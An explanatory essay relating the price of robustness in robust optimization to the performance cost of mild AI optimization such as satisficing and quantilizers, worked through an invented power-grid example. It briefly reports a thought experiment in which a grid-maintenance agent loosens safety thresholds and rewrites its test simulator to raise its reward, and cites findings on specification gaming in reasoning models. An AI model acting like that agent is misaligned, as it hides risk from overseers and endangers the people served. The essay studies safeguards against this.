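# When the price of robustness is a guide to the cost of mild AI optimization, and when it misleads

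## Two kinds of caution and the two ways to measure what they cost

Optimization is the search for the option that scores highest on some measure. An optimizer, usually a computer program, needs a model, which predicts what each option would lead to, and an objective, which scores each prediction. Either can be wrong. Robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics, protects a decision against errors in the model's input data. Mild optimization, an idea from AI safety research, protects against an objective that leaves out something people care about. Both work by passing over the highest-scoring option, so both can lead to a worse result when the model and the objective were right all along. Researchers have measured this loss for robust decisions in many fields and for mild optimization in far fewer, so people may be tempted to use the figures for the first to estimate the second.

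Suppose a company runs a small power grid (all the numbers here are invented). Every evening it must commit to which plants to warm up for the next day, before it knows how much electricity its customers will use. A program draws up the schedule using a model that contains each plant's capacity and fuel cost, along with a forecast that demand will peak at 1,000 megawatts. The program's objective is to maximize the amount left over from a daily budget of $600,000, measured in thousands of dollars. The cheapest schedule that meets the forecast costs $500,000, so it scores 100.

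This schedule can fail in two different ways. Demand may climb to 1,060 megawatts, in which case the data were wrong. Or the forecast may be perfect, but the cheapest schedule may run an old turbine so hard that it cracks, and the daily fuel budget doesn't include that loss.

### Caution about the data

Robust optimization deals with the demand problem. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, a survey by Goerigk and Schöbel (2015), uses the term nominal scenario for the expected or most typical values of the uncertain data, which here means the forecast. Around it the modeller draws an uncertainty set, which contains every scenario likely enough to worry about. For the grid, that might be any peak between 940 and 1,060 megawatts. A strictly robust schedule has to work in every scenario in the set, and of those schedules the program picks the one whose worst case is cheapest. Here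 that means warming up one more plant. If the forecast turns out right, the robust schedule costs $508,000, which is $8,000 more than was needed that day. Researchers call this extra cost the price of robustness.

The price of robustness depends heavily on the uncertainty set. Strict robustness makes sense for a bridge, which must stand up under any traffic, but Goerigk and Schöbel point out that a strictly robust railway timetable would need so much buffer time that nobody could use it. Much of the later work looks for protection that sacrifices less performance. Bertsimas and Sim observed that the uncertain numbers in a problem rarely all take their worst values at once, and proposed guarding only against cases in which at most a chosen number of them do. In another variant, light robustness, the planner first fixes how much worse than the optimum the schedule may be in the nominal scenario,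 then looks for the most reliable schedule within that limit.

### Caution about the objective

None of this helps with the turbine, because considering a wider range of demand scenarios doesn't change the objective, which doesn't account for cracks in the metal.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a more alarming version of the same problem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They imagine an AI agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on how few outages occur and on whether its code keeps passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator to keep passing the tests. Its reward is higher than ever, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has gone up. This is a thought experiment, but it isolates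 the mechanism well because the agent understands the grid perfectly and a less competent agent would have done less harm. Marklund and colleagues add that designers can usually patch a loophole once they find it, but there are too many to list in advance.

Mild optimization covers any design that deliberately stops short of the highest-scoring option. The idea is that when a ranking is flawed, the strangest and most damaging options tend to be at the very top. The oldest version is satisficing, which means setting a threshold and accepting an option whose score reaches it. It comes from the economist Herbert Simon, whose work in the 1950s had nothing to do with safety. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the available options well, has stable preferences, and can calculate which option best satisfies them.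 In Simon's account, real people and firms stop when they find something good enough. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing"*, traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*.

Simon's satisficer stops because searching takes effort, and the effort it saves partly makes up for its lower score. An AI system may satisfice even when it could easily have kept searching. It then accepts a lower score in exchange for protection, and saves very little effort.

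For the grid, a satisficing program might accept any schedule that scores at least 90. It then loses at most 10 points from the maximum of 100, and light robustness limits the loss in the same way. But light robustness uses that allowance to make the schedule reliable in a list of scenarios, and a plain satisficer has no such list. The schedule that scores 100 and involves the cracked turbine also meets the threshold, so the program could still choose it.

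The quantilizer is an attempt to fix this. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, and MIRI's *New paper* announcement describes how it works. The designer first chooses a base distribution, a spread of actions assumed to be acceptably safe on average, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the stated objective and picks at random from the top fraction, q. Suppose the company collects 1,000 schedules that experienced dispatchers might have drawn up. With q at 0.1, the program picks one of the best 100 at random. It will usually beat the average dispatcher on cost, and it will seldom do anything no dispatcher would have considered. Taylor proved an upper bound on the quantilizer's expected harm, which depends on q and on how harmful the base distribution is.

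### Two measures of the cost

Write U for the stated objective, the value the program computes from the model and objective it was given. Write U* for the true objective, the value people actually get, including whatever the program failed to count. Let m be the maximizing choice and c the cautious one. Two differences are worth keeping apart:

C = U(m) − U(c), the cost under the stated model

N = U*(c) − U*(m), the net effect in the world

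C is the apparent cost of caution in the program's own accounting, and N is what people gain or lose from that caution. Suppose the power company's demand does reach 1,060 megawatts. The robust schedule burns $7,000 of extra fuel. With the cheapest schedule, the company falls short and has to buy emergency power from a neighbouring grid for $30,000.

| | Valued by the stated objective (U) | Valued by the true objective (U*) |
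|---|---|---|
| Maximizing choice (m) | 100 | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Cautious choice (c) | 92 | 92 − 7 = 85 |

C is 100 − 92 = 8 and N is 85 − 70 = 15, so caution was expected to lose $8,000 but gained $15,000. If the neighbour had instead sold the emergency power for $10,000, the maximizing schedule would have ended the day at 90. N would then be 85 − 90 = −5, and the company would have done better with the maximizing schedule. C would still be 8, because it depends only on the program's estimates from the evening before.

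A little algebra connects the two. Let E(x) = U(x) − U*(x) be the amount by which the stated objective overrates option x. Then

N = E(m) − E(c) − C.

Caution helps when it reduces overrating by more than it gives up on the stated objective. In the first case, the program overrated the maximizing schedule by 30 and the cautious one by 7. Caution therefore reduced overrating by 23 and gave up 8, for a net gain of 15. In the second case, it reduced overrating by only 3, which is less than the 8 it gave up. If the stated objective is exactly right, both errors are zero and N is −C.

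The same four numbers could describe a quantilizer. Suppose the forecast was perfect, the cheapest schedule did $30,000 of damage to the turbine, and the schedules in the dispatchers' top tenth score 92 and do $7,000 of damage on average. C is again 8 and N, on average, is again 15. The two cases differ in how much the company could have known beforehand. It can use years of demand records to estimate how often the peak reaches 1,060 megawatts, and therefore roughly what robustness is worth. The turbine damage is an unmodelled harm, a loss in the true objective that the stated one leaves out, so the company can't put the 30 in the table until somebody thinks to inspect the turbine.

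C can never be negative, whichever kind of caution produced it. The maximizing choice has the highest U of all the options by definition, so no other choice can have a higher U, and neither can the average of a random draw. This applies to robust schedules too, because the nominal scenario belongs to the uncertainty set, so a strictly robust schedule also works in the nominal scenario and was one of the maximizer's options. (A real program may fail to find the maximum. If a cautious program then scores higher, the result is evidence of a poor search, not evidence about caution.) So "it loses value even when the model is right" is true of both robust and mild optimization and can't be used to tell them apart. Any real difference must lie in what is gained in exchange for the loss, what makes the loss large or small, and whether it can be recovered.

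Published prices of robustness sometimes measure something other than C. According to Goerigk and Schöbel, the most widely used figure is the worst-case value of the robust solution divided by the nominal value of the nominal optimum. In the example, the robust schedule costs $515,000 at worst and the nominal optimum costs $500,000 under the forecast, so the published premium would be 3 percent. Under the forecast, the robust schedule costs $508,000, a premium of 1.6 percent. Using the published ratio as C would therefore overstate C by a factor of nearly two.

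A worse problem is that N can mostly reflect the price somebody chose for a blackout. If no neighbour has power to sell, the cheapest schedule is infeasible, meaning that it breaks a constraint that had to hold, and some customers lose power. Someone then has to put a price on the blackout to calculate U*(m). At $16,000 N is 1, and at $1 million it is 985. Goerigk and Schöbel make a related complaint that the price of robustness includes only the extra cost of the robust solution, although under uncertainty that solution may well save money and the nominal one may not work at all. They find no "golden rule" for a fair comparison.

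### Why designers want the comparison

The question comes up, for example, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that safety-critical AI systems carry assurances like those regulators demand of aircraft and nuclear plants. The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The proposed applications include power grids.

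Parts of the framework already work much like robust optimization. Where the world model cannot predict people precisely, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it should list a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should check the specification against each one. They also show how to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that comes to about 90 percent. But ε measures only errors in the world model, so the formula does not account for harms that nobody wrote into the specification.

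They warn that a proxy for harm may track people's judgement in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a system optimizes for it, so a specification may need to be very accurate when the system is a strong planner. They also require that a specification can be satisfied completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure", which is close to satisficing. A system can fully meet "keep the chance of a blackout below one in a million per day", whereas it can never finish saving money. But many schedules will meet the blackout limit, and something has to choose among them. If a program picks the cheapest, it brings back the optimization pressure, which then acts on whatever the specification leaves out.

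There is some evidence that the verifier might not catch the omission. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), researchers had language models write the rules of games as code for a planning program to use, and checked the code against randomly sampled play. They built a small game, Beacon, in which a faulty piece of code passed the check and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random play-throughs with one from a competent planner exposed the fault, through 4 mismatches in 8,190 comparisons. The error affected situations that skilled play reaches all the time but random play almost never does. The researchers designed Beacon to make this happen, and random sampling is a much weaker check than the proofs Dalrymple and colleagues hope for. But a proof can also miss errors. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects to their framework that if the world model is fundamentally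 wrong, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. Dalrymple and colleagues would presumably answer that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least writes them down where others can challenge them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supports the same conclusion more generally. It proves that when the set of available policies is rich enough, every imperfect model is exploitable, which roughly means that it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real world. For such a pair, choosing the policy with the lower stated score gives a positive N. The proof covers only finite settings and does not distinguish trivial reversals from disastrous ones, so a designer cannot use it to decide whether a particular cautious policy is worth having.

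The gap also appears in practice. Today's AI systems find loopholes in their objectives, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training models to reason by reinforcement learning substantially raises the rate at which they do so. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) understandably concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on how hard it optimizes.

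It remains unclear how much performance an agent would lose under such a limit. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some degree of restraint lets an agent with a flawed objective do better than an agent that knows nothing, but they don't quantify the value given up. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers predict that satisficers and quantilizers would carry "a significant performance cost", because holding back restricts all of an agent's planning, and they do not expect the trade-off to be worthwhile. They cite no measurement and acknowledge that most methods of this type have not been tried in frontier systems.

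Their judgement matters because of what Dalrymple and colleagues call the "safety tax": the more a safeguard costs, the stronger the incentive to skip it. On a power grid or in a data centre, where operators work hard for the last percent of efficiency, a C of 1 percent and a C of 20 percent would lead to very different decisions. Robust optimization research has produced many such figures for these systems, and they may carry over to mild optimization as estimates of C if similar factors determine C in both cases. Estimates of N are harder to carry over because N also depends on E(m), which is unknown for a harm that nobody has modelled.

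## What theory says about robust solutions winning back their cost

Caution can make up for the value it gives up only by reducing overrating. Some overrating occurs even when every estimate is right on average, because the option with the highest estimate is usually one that was overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

### Disappointment without loss

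Suppose the power company compares ten schedules that are all truly worth 100, and its estimate of each carries random noise with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the best-looking schedule will have an estimate of about 115.4, but it will deliver only 100. The company will almost certainly be disappointed, since the chance that all ten estimates fall below 100 is one in 1,024. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, works through this equal-value case in formulas. The gap grows with the number of options, and *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about 0.85 standard deviations of the noise for three options and about 2 for thirty.

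Optimizing less would not have recovered the missing 15.4, because none of the ten schedules would have delivered more than 100. A wary planner who takes the schedule with the second-highest estimate, about 110.0, also gets 100, and so is less disappointed but no better off. In the notation of the previous section, C is 5.4, E(m) is 15.4 and E(c) is 10.0, so N is 15.4 − 10.0 − 5.4 = 0.

Disappointment is in fact a poor guide to loss. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With no spacing, disappointment is at its largest, 0.85 standard deviations, and nobody can choose wrongly. With values one standard deviation apart, disappointment averages 0.54 and the planner finds the best option 73 percent of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. (The original paper had 0.22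 in place of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than its first readers thought.)

Caution can change the choice for the better when some estimates are noisier than others. In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the planner starts with a prior, a belief about what schedules of this sort are usually worth, and pulls each estimate towards it, pulling harder on the noisier ones. Suppose true values average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Schedule A has an estimate of 120 with noise of 20, and schedule B has an estimate of 112 with noise of 5. Each estimate keeps a fraction of its excess over 100, equal to the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and noise variances. That fraction is 100/500 for A and 100/125 for B, so the corrected values are 104 and 109.6, and the planner chooses B. For choosing B over A, C is 8 and the expected N is 5.6.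 If both estimates had noise of 10, the correction would halve both excesses and leave A ahead.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, classes this as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Other corrections estimate the true value of the winning treatment in an experiment. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several of these and finds that none is best in every case. Cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to pick the winner and to value it, does best when the treatments are similar, while resampling methods often have low error when the differences are moderate.

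### A worst case that acts like a penalty on variance

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead treats the observed data as a rough guide to the probabilities and chooses the decision with the best worst-case result across distributions close to that data. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) works out how this affects results on new data.

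Let f(x, Y) be the reward from decision x when the uncertain quantity turns out to be Y, and let P be the true distribution of Y. The planner has n observations, which form the empirical distribution P_n. Empirical optimization, also called sample average approximation, picks the x with the highest average reward over those observations. The DRO planner instead picks the x that maximizes

min over Q of { E_Q[f(x, Y)] + (1/δ) H(Q, P_n) }.

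Here Q is any reweighting of the observations, and H measures how far it departs from the weights in the data. If the data give observation i weight p_i and Q gives it q_i, then H is the sum of p_i φ(q_i/p_i), where φ is a convex function that is zero when the two weights agree. The number δ sets the amount of robustness. When δ is close to zero, departures from the data carry a heavy penalty and the worst Q is nearly P_n. For small δ and smooth φ,

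min over Q of { … } ≈ E[f(x, Y)] − (δ / 2φ″(1)) Var[f(x, Y)],

with the mean and variance both taken over the data.

The choice φ(z) = (z − 1)²/2, for which φ″(1) = 1, shows where the variance comes from. The worst Q then lowers the weight of observations with above-average rewards and raises the weight of those with below-average rewards, in proportion to their distance from the average. The more spread out the rewards are, the more this reweighting can lower the mean. Suppose schedule A scored 80 on half of the days on record and 120 on the other half, and δ is 0.01. The worst Q shifts the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the average from 100 to 96, and the penalty adds back 2. The result is 98, exactly 100 minus 0.005 times the variance of 400. A schedule that scores 99 every day stays at 99, so the DRO planner prefers it, and C is 1.

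### Why a little robustness costs so little

Now let the planner adjust the decision continuously. Let x be the reserve capacity above the level that maximizes the average score, and suppose that near this level the average is 100 − x² and the variance is 400 − 40x. (These numbers are invented too. The variance falls with x because extra reserve softens the bad days.) The robust planner maximizes

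100 − x² − (δ/2)(400 − 40x),

which gives x = 10δ.

| δ | Extra reserve | Average score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 380 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 99 | 360 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 96 | 320 |

Each doubling of δ doubles the reduction in variance and quadruples the loss in the average. The average has a smooth peak at x = 0, where it is flat, so a short step away barely lowers it. The variance usually isn't flat at that point, so the same step reduces it roughly in proportion to the step's length.

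Gotoh and colleagues prove this in general for smooth, strictly concave rewards, meaning rewards that fall ever faster on either side of a single best decision. A robustness of δ moves the decision by an amount proportional to δ, in whichever direction best trades the mean reward against its variance. On new data, the variance of the reward falls in proportion to δ, and the mean falls in proportion to δ². The ratio of these leading terms gives the mean lost per unit of variance removed, δ/(4φ″(1)), which goes to zero with δ.

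The same reasoning applies to C, because the stated objective here is the average over the data, which is also flat at its maximum. A small price of robustness may therefore reflect little more than a small step near a smooth peak. This reasoning doesn't apply to decisions that can only be made in whole units. The power company in the earlier example had to warm up a whole plant or none, so its first step towards robustness cost $8,000. The result also covers only small δ. In the experiments of Gotoh and colleagues, once δ was large, further increases lowered the mean faster and reduced the variance less.

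### How the average can rise

So far we have assumed the planner knows which reserve level maximizes the true average. In practice the planner estimates that level from the n observations, with a typical error proportional to 1/√n. Because the reward is concave, errors in either direction reduce it, so the average reward across the planner's possible decisions is lower than the reward from the average decision (Jensen's inequality). Robustness can change the size of this loss.

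Suppose the gap between the estimated reserve and the best level has a variance of 900/n, where n is the number of days of records. With 100 days, the variance is 9 and the average score is 100 − 9 = 91. Suppose also that robustness reduces the variance to (900/n)(1 − 2δ). The planner loses 100δ² by moving the decision away from the peak but gains 1,800δ/n from the smaller variance. The best δ is 9/n, or 0.09 with 100 days, which raises the average score to 91.81. By the planner's own estimates C is 0.81, but overrating falls by 1.62, so N is +0.81. With 1,000 days, the best δ is 0.009 and the gain is only 0.0081, a hundred times smaller.

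Gotoh and colleagues call this the Jensen effect. It adds a term proportional to δ/n to the expected reward. This term can be positive or negative, depending on the problem, because robustness can also make the estimated decision more erratic or move it to where errors do more harm. On real data, the average reward rose by about 1 percent in one application and fell at every level of robustness in another.

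### Optimism can win too

If the Jensen term has the wrong sign, a planner can reverse its effect by making δ negative. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, call this distributionally optimistic optimization, in which the planner chooses the decision that does best under the most favourable distribution near the data. They prove that unless the Jensen term is zero, some robust or optimistic solution has a higher expected reward on new data than the solution from empirical optimization. The best δ is again of order 1/n, and the gain is of order 1/n².

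Their example is a shop that buys an item for 9 and sells it for 10. Unsold stock is worth nothing. They simulated 5,000 data sets of 30 demand observations each and solved the problem for a range of δ. No robust solution did better than empirical optimization, which earned 189 on average. The best optimistic solution earned 193.

So when DRO raises an average, it is hard to credit the worst-case viewpoint itself. Any small change to the decision can help if it is in the right direction, which here was towards less caution. The optimistic solution also has a serious drawback, which is its sensitivity. Gotoh and colleagues measure sensitivity as the rate at which the expected reward falls when the probabilities begin to move in the worst direction. For this kind of DRO, that rate is proportional to the variance of the reward. Optimistic solutions are always more sensitive than the empirical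 one when δ is small, and robust solutions are always less sensitive. In the shop, the extra 4 came with a large increase in variance.

The planner must also work out whether δ should be positive or negative. Gotoh and colleagues tried the bootstrap, which imitates new data by resampling the old. It gave the correct sign 88 percent of the time with 30 observations, but only 49 percent of the time with 15, which is no better than chance.

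### Lam's impossibility theorem

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion within a day of the first version of the optimism paper. Lam studies the optimality gap, the difference between the true expected result of a decision and that of the best possible decision. The theorem covers any adjustment with a strength λ that reduces to empirical optimization at λ = 0, and it has these conditions:

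- the solution responds smoothly to the data and to λ
- the number of decision variables stays fixed while the sample grows large
- λ shrinks to zero as the sample grows
- the adjustment moves the decision in a direction that affects the objective.

The observations must also be independent draws from the distribution to which the decision will later be applied. Under these conditions, no choice of λ improves on empirical optimization in the following sense. For any penalty that is increasing and convex in the optimality gap, the expected penalty under empirical optimization is no higher than under the adjusted method, up to an error that becomes negligible in large samples. Convexity means that large gaps weigh at least proportionally. The result applies to DRO with divergence penalties, to the Wasserstein version (which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into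 another), to the penalties common in machine learning and to Bayesian variants.

The reserve example, where a decision that misses by x has a gap of x², illustrates the proof. If the data lead the planner to a reserve that is 3 too high or 3 too low with equal chance, the gap is 9 either way. If the planner then adds 3 to every decision as a precaution, the reserve is either 6 too high or exactly right, so the gap is 36 or 0, with an average of 18. The adjustment raises the average gap and makes the outcome more variable. It helps when the original reserve is too low, but the planner can't tell from the data when that is the case.

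In general, the squared miss contains the sampling error squared, the shift squared, and a product of the two. The product averages to zero because the sampling error is as likely to point one way as the other. If the shift is much smaller than 1/√n, its effect is negligible compared with the sampling error. If it is much larger, it outweighs the sampling error and makes the decision worse. When the shift and the sampling error are of similar size, the squared shift and the product both matter, as in the example.

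### How both results can be true

Gotoh and colleagues found a gain of order 1/n², while Lam's theorem compares the methods at order 1/n, which is also the order of the loss from sampling error. In the reserve example with 100 days of records, the loss from sampling error is 9, and the best robust adjustment recovers 0.81. With 1,000 days, the loss is 0.9, and the adjustment recovers less than a hundredth of it. Gotoh and colleagues accept that the advantage vanishes as the sample grows without bound, and they call it "at best modest" for data sets of moderate size.

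Lam adds that a shift that improves the average can still not be worth making. With 100 days of data, the shift of 0.9 improves the average by 0.81, but in any one data set it helps or hurts by about 5.4, depending on the direction of the sampling error. With 1,000 days, the gain is 0.0081 and the fluctuation is about 0.17. The gain shrinks faster than the fluctuation as the sample grows, so it matters less in larger samples.

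Gotoh and colleagues see the lower variance of the reward as the main benefit of DRO. Lam replies that a company that uses a decision many times will see the daily ups and downs average out, and that if it dislikes risk, it should have put that into the objective. This seems right when tomorrow's demand comes from the same distribution as the records. But Gotoh and colleagues care about variance mostly as a measure of sensitivity to a wrong distribution, and an error in the distribution doesn't average out. Lam's theorem shows that DRO is a poor remedy for sampling noise in large samples, but not what DRO is worth if demand has shifted since the company collected its records.

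Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) go further in this direction in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, saying that better average performance from DRO "is not guaranteed" and will probably be small if it occurs. They treat DRO as a way to trade average performance for lower sensitivity. The kind of sensitivity it reduces depends on the uncertainty set. A limit on a smooth divergence controls the standard deviation of the cost, whereas a limit on total variation, the amount of probability moved, controls the gap between the highest and lowest possible costs. Where robustness would sacrifice much average performance, they also suggest changing the system itself. In one inventory problem, contracts that allow returns reduce the sensitivity directly.

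A robust solution can do worse than a non-robust one even when the reference distribution is wrong. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, consider a newspaper seller who pays 0.1 per copy and charges 2. Their reference distribution for demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Empirical optimization on 1,000 simulated observations orders 116.60 copies, and DRO orders 111.54. If the reference is correct, the smaller order gives up less than 0.2 percent of expected profit, because expected profit is again nearly flat around its peak. But the larger order earned more under most of the other normal distributions they tried inside the uncertainty set, and its advantage where it did better was much bigger than its shortfall where it did worse. An unsold copy costs the seller much less than a missed sale, so guarding against low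 demand protects against the smaller loss.

One proposal is to minimize regret instead, the shortfall from the best decision for whichever distribution turns out to be true. In smooth problems with a single best decision and a small uncertainty set, this gives almost the same answer as empirical optimization. When the loss is a strictly convex quadratic, the two answers are identical for Wasserstein distances of order 2 or higher, which weigh each move of probability by the square or a higher power of its length.

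### Where caution still helps

Lam lists situations that the theorem doesn't cover. One is when samples are small. For some inventory problems, a method called operational statistics searches a wider class of rules for turning data into decisions, and it beats empirical optimization at every sample size and for every value of the unknown parameters. Another is when there are many variables relative to the amount of data, but only a few of the variables matter. Penalties such as the LASSO, which sets many coefficients to zero, are useful there, and some forms of Wasserstein DRO are equivalent to such penalties.

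Caution can also help when a problem isn't smooth. The optimality gap of empirical optimization may then shrink only like 1/√n, and in certain examples a variance-penalizing form of DRO restores the faster rate of 1/n. A company that solves many similar problems at once can do better by pulling the solutions towards a common value, much as Smith and Winkler's planner pulls estimates towards a prior. When decisions depend on side information such as the weather, fitting the prediction and the decision together can help.

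Lam also defends DRO as a way to bound the expected cost, whether or not it improves average performance. If the uncertainty set contains the true distribution with 95 percent confidence, the worst-case cost is an upper limit on the true expected cost with at least that confidence. Someone responsible for a hospital's power supply may care more about a dependable limit than about a small gain in efficiency. However, a valid limit is weak evidence that the decision is good, because a planner can always get one by making the set enormous.

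### How the premium shrinks as data accumulate

Whether a robust decision's performance loss disappears with more data depends on how the modeller defines the uncertainty set. A ball around the observed distribution can shrink to a point as the sample grows, and the robust decision then converges to the best one. Lam contrasts this with sets that use only partial information, such as all distributions with a given mean and range. Many distributions share a mean and range, however precisely the modeller knows them, so the robust decision generally doesn't converge to the best one and the loss remains. Such sets make more sense when data are scarce, for example on extreme events.

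For a divergence ball over a finite list of outcomes, the radius needed to contain the true distribution with a fixed confidence falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. In Lam's expansion, the distance between the robust decision and the empirical one is proportional to the square root of the radius. Near a smooth peak, the premium grows with the square of that distance, so it also falls in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 days of records to 10,000 brings the robust decision ten times closer to the empirical one and makes the premium a hundred times smaller.

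The premium falls at the same rate as the loss from sampling error, so the ratio between them stays constant for a planner who insists on 95 percent confidence at every sample size. Gotoh and colleagues object that the customary levels of 90, 95 and 99 percent have no particular connection with good results on new data, and in their portfolio example these levels produced very conservative decisions. They prefer to estimate the mean and variance at each δ by resampling and stop where further robustness would worsen the mean too much.

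More data also reduces only some kinds of uncertainty. Better data on how often demand reaches 1,060 megawatts won't stop demand from reaching it, so a schedule that has to work at every peak from 940 to 1,060 will still need the extra plant. A quantilizer also solves a worst-case problem, but the worst case it considers is over harms that the stated objective omits, such as the cracked turbine. A longer record of demand therefore gives the power company no reason to lower q.

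## What theory says about the cost of satisficing and quantilization

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent can safely maximize a flawed objective. Suppose U differs from U* by at most ε for every available option. The agent then loses at most 2ε by maximizing U, because U can overrate the option it chooses by at most ε and underrate the truly best option by at most ε. In the identity N = E(m) − E(c) − C, E(m) − E(c) is likewise at most 2ε, so any cautious choice with a C above 2ε leaves people worse off than maximizing would.

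A small error on tested examples gives no such limit, because optimization may lead to a policy unlike any that people have tested. The power company's daily budget, for example, has matched the true cost of its dispatchers' schedules fairly well, but nobody knows how well it would match the cost of a schedule that no dispatcher would draw up. A quantilizer needs only the average error over ordinary actions, which the company knows something about.

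### Taylor's bound on harm

Taylor's 2016 guarantee rests on how often a quantilizer takes each action. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Drawing only from the top fraction q multiplies the probabilities of the actions in it by 1/q, so that they again add up to 1. (If an action straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

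Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the unmodelled harm from action a, which is zero or more, and let k be its average under the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected harm is

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a) = k/q.

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and at q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The designer needs an estimate of k but doesn't need to know which actions cause the harm.

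Suppose the 1,000 schedules collected from dispatchers do $700 of damage to the turbine on average. The 100 best-scoring schedules can then do at most $7,000 on average, and only if they cause all the damage. Choosing the single best-scoring schedule is quantilizing with q = 0.001, which raises the limit to $700,000. There is no such limit for a schedule outside the collection, because the dispatchers' record contains no information about it.

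Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher stated score. If a strategy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, an adversary could put all the hidden harm on that action and push the expected harm above k/q. For the limit to hold for every possible pattern of harm, the strategy must therefore cap each action's probability at 1/q times its base probability. Under that cap, a strategy scores highest by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as allowed and leaving out the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

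Skipping the very top of the ranking, where the most suspicious options are, would not improve the worst case. A program that skipped the top 1 percent and drew from the next 10 percent would still take some actions 10 times as often as the dispatchers do. Its worst case would be just as bad as if it drew from the top 10 percent, and it would score lower. A designer with evidence that the top options are especially harmful should use it, but that evidence goes beyond k, which is all that Taylor's theorem assumes.

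### A robust problem with hidden rewards

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formulation that makes the link with robust optimization explicit. Carey splits the true objective into two parts, U* = U + I. The hidden reward I(a) contains whatever the designer left out, so it equals −E(a), the overrating with its sign reversed. Human demonstrations serve as the base distribution D. The assumption is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then demonstrate it properly, so the average hidden reward over the demonstrations is at least −k. The agent chooses a strategy S, which assigns a probability to each action, to solve

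max over S of min over I of { E_S[U + I] }, subject to E_D[I] ≥ −k,

where E_S and E_D are averages over actions drawn from S and D.

The DRO planner in the previous section solved a problem of the same form, with probability distributions in place of hidden rewards. When hidden rewards are never positive, the solution to the hidden-reward problem is a quantilizer. So a quantilizer is a robust solution in the mathematical sense, and its C is a price of robustness. We can infer little from this about the size of C, because a set of possible hidden rewards has little in common with a range of demand forecasts.

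Carey then shows that the best strategy depends on what values the hidden reward can take.

| Possible hidden rewards | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above b | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −L | Maximizer or imitator | The larger of max U − L and E_D[U] − k |
| No limit either way | Imitator | E_D[U] − k |

An imitator draws from the base distribution. Suppose the maximizing schedule scores 100, the top tenth of the dispatchers' schedules averages 92, all their schedules average 70, and k is 0.7 (in thousands of dollars, as before).

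Taylor's original setting has b = 0, so actions can have hidden harms but no hidden benefits. The quantilizer's guaranteed average is then 92 − 7 = 85, against 69.3 for imitation. The guarantee is weaker if hidden benefits of up to 10 are possible. For example, the dispatchers' more expensive schedules might keep spare plants warm, which helps in emergencies but earns nothing in the budget. If 900 of the 1,000 schedules each have a hidden benefit of 10, the other 100 could each do hidden damage of 97 and the average hidden effect would still be −0.7. The quantilizer could then select only from the 100 harmful schedules, so its guarantee drops to 92 − 97 = −5. MIRI mentions a related weakness: quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

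If hidden rewards can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −L, quantilizing has no advantage. In the worst case, every schedule in the top tenth carries the full loss L, while benefits elsewhere keep the dispatchers' average at −0.7. Quantilizing then guarantees only 92 − L, while maximizing guarantees 100 − L. If L is 20, maximizing guarantees 80, which also beats imitation. If L is 50, it guarantees only 50, so imitation is better. Mixing maximizing with imitation doesn't help, because the mixture's guarantee lies between those of the two methods.

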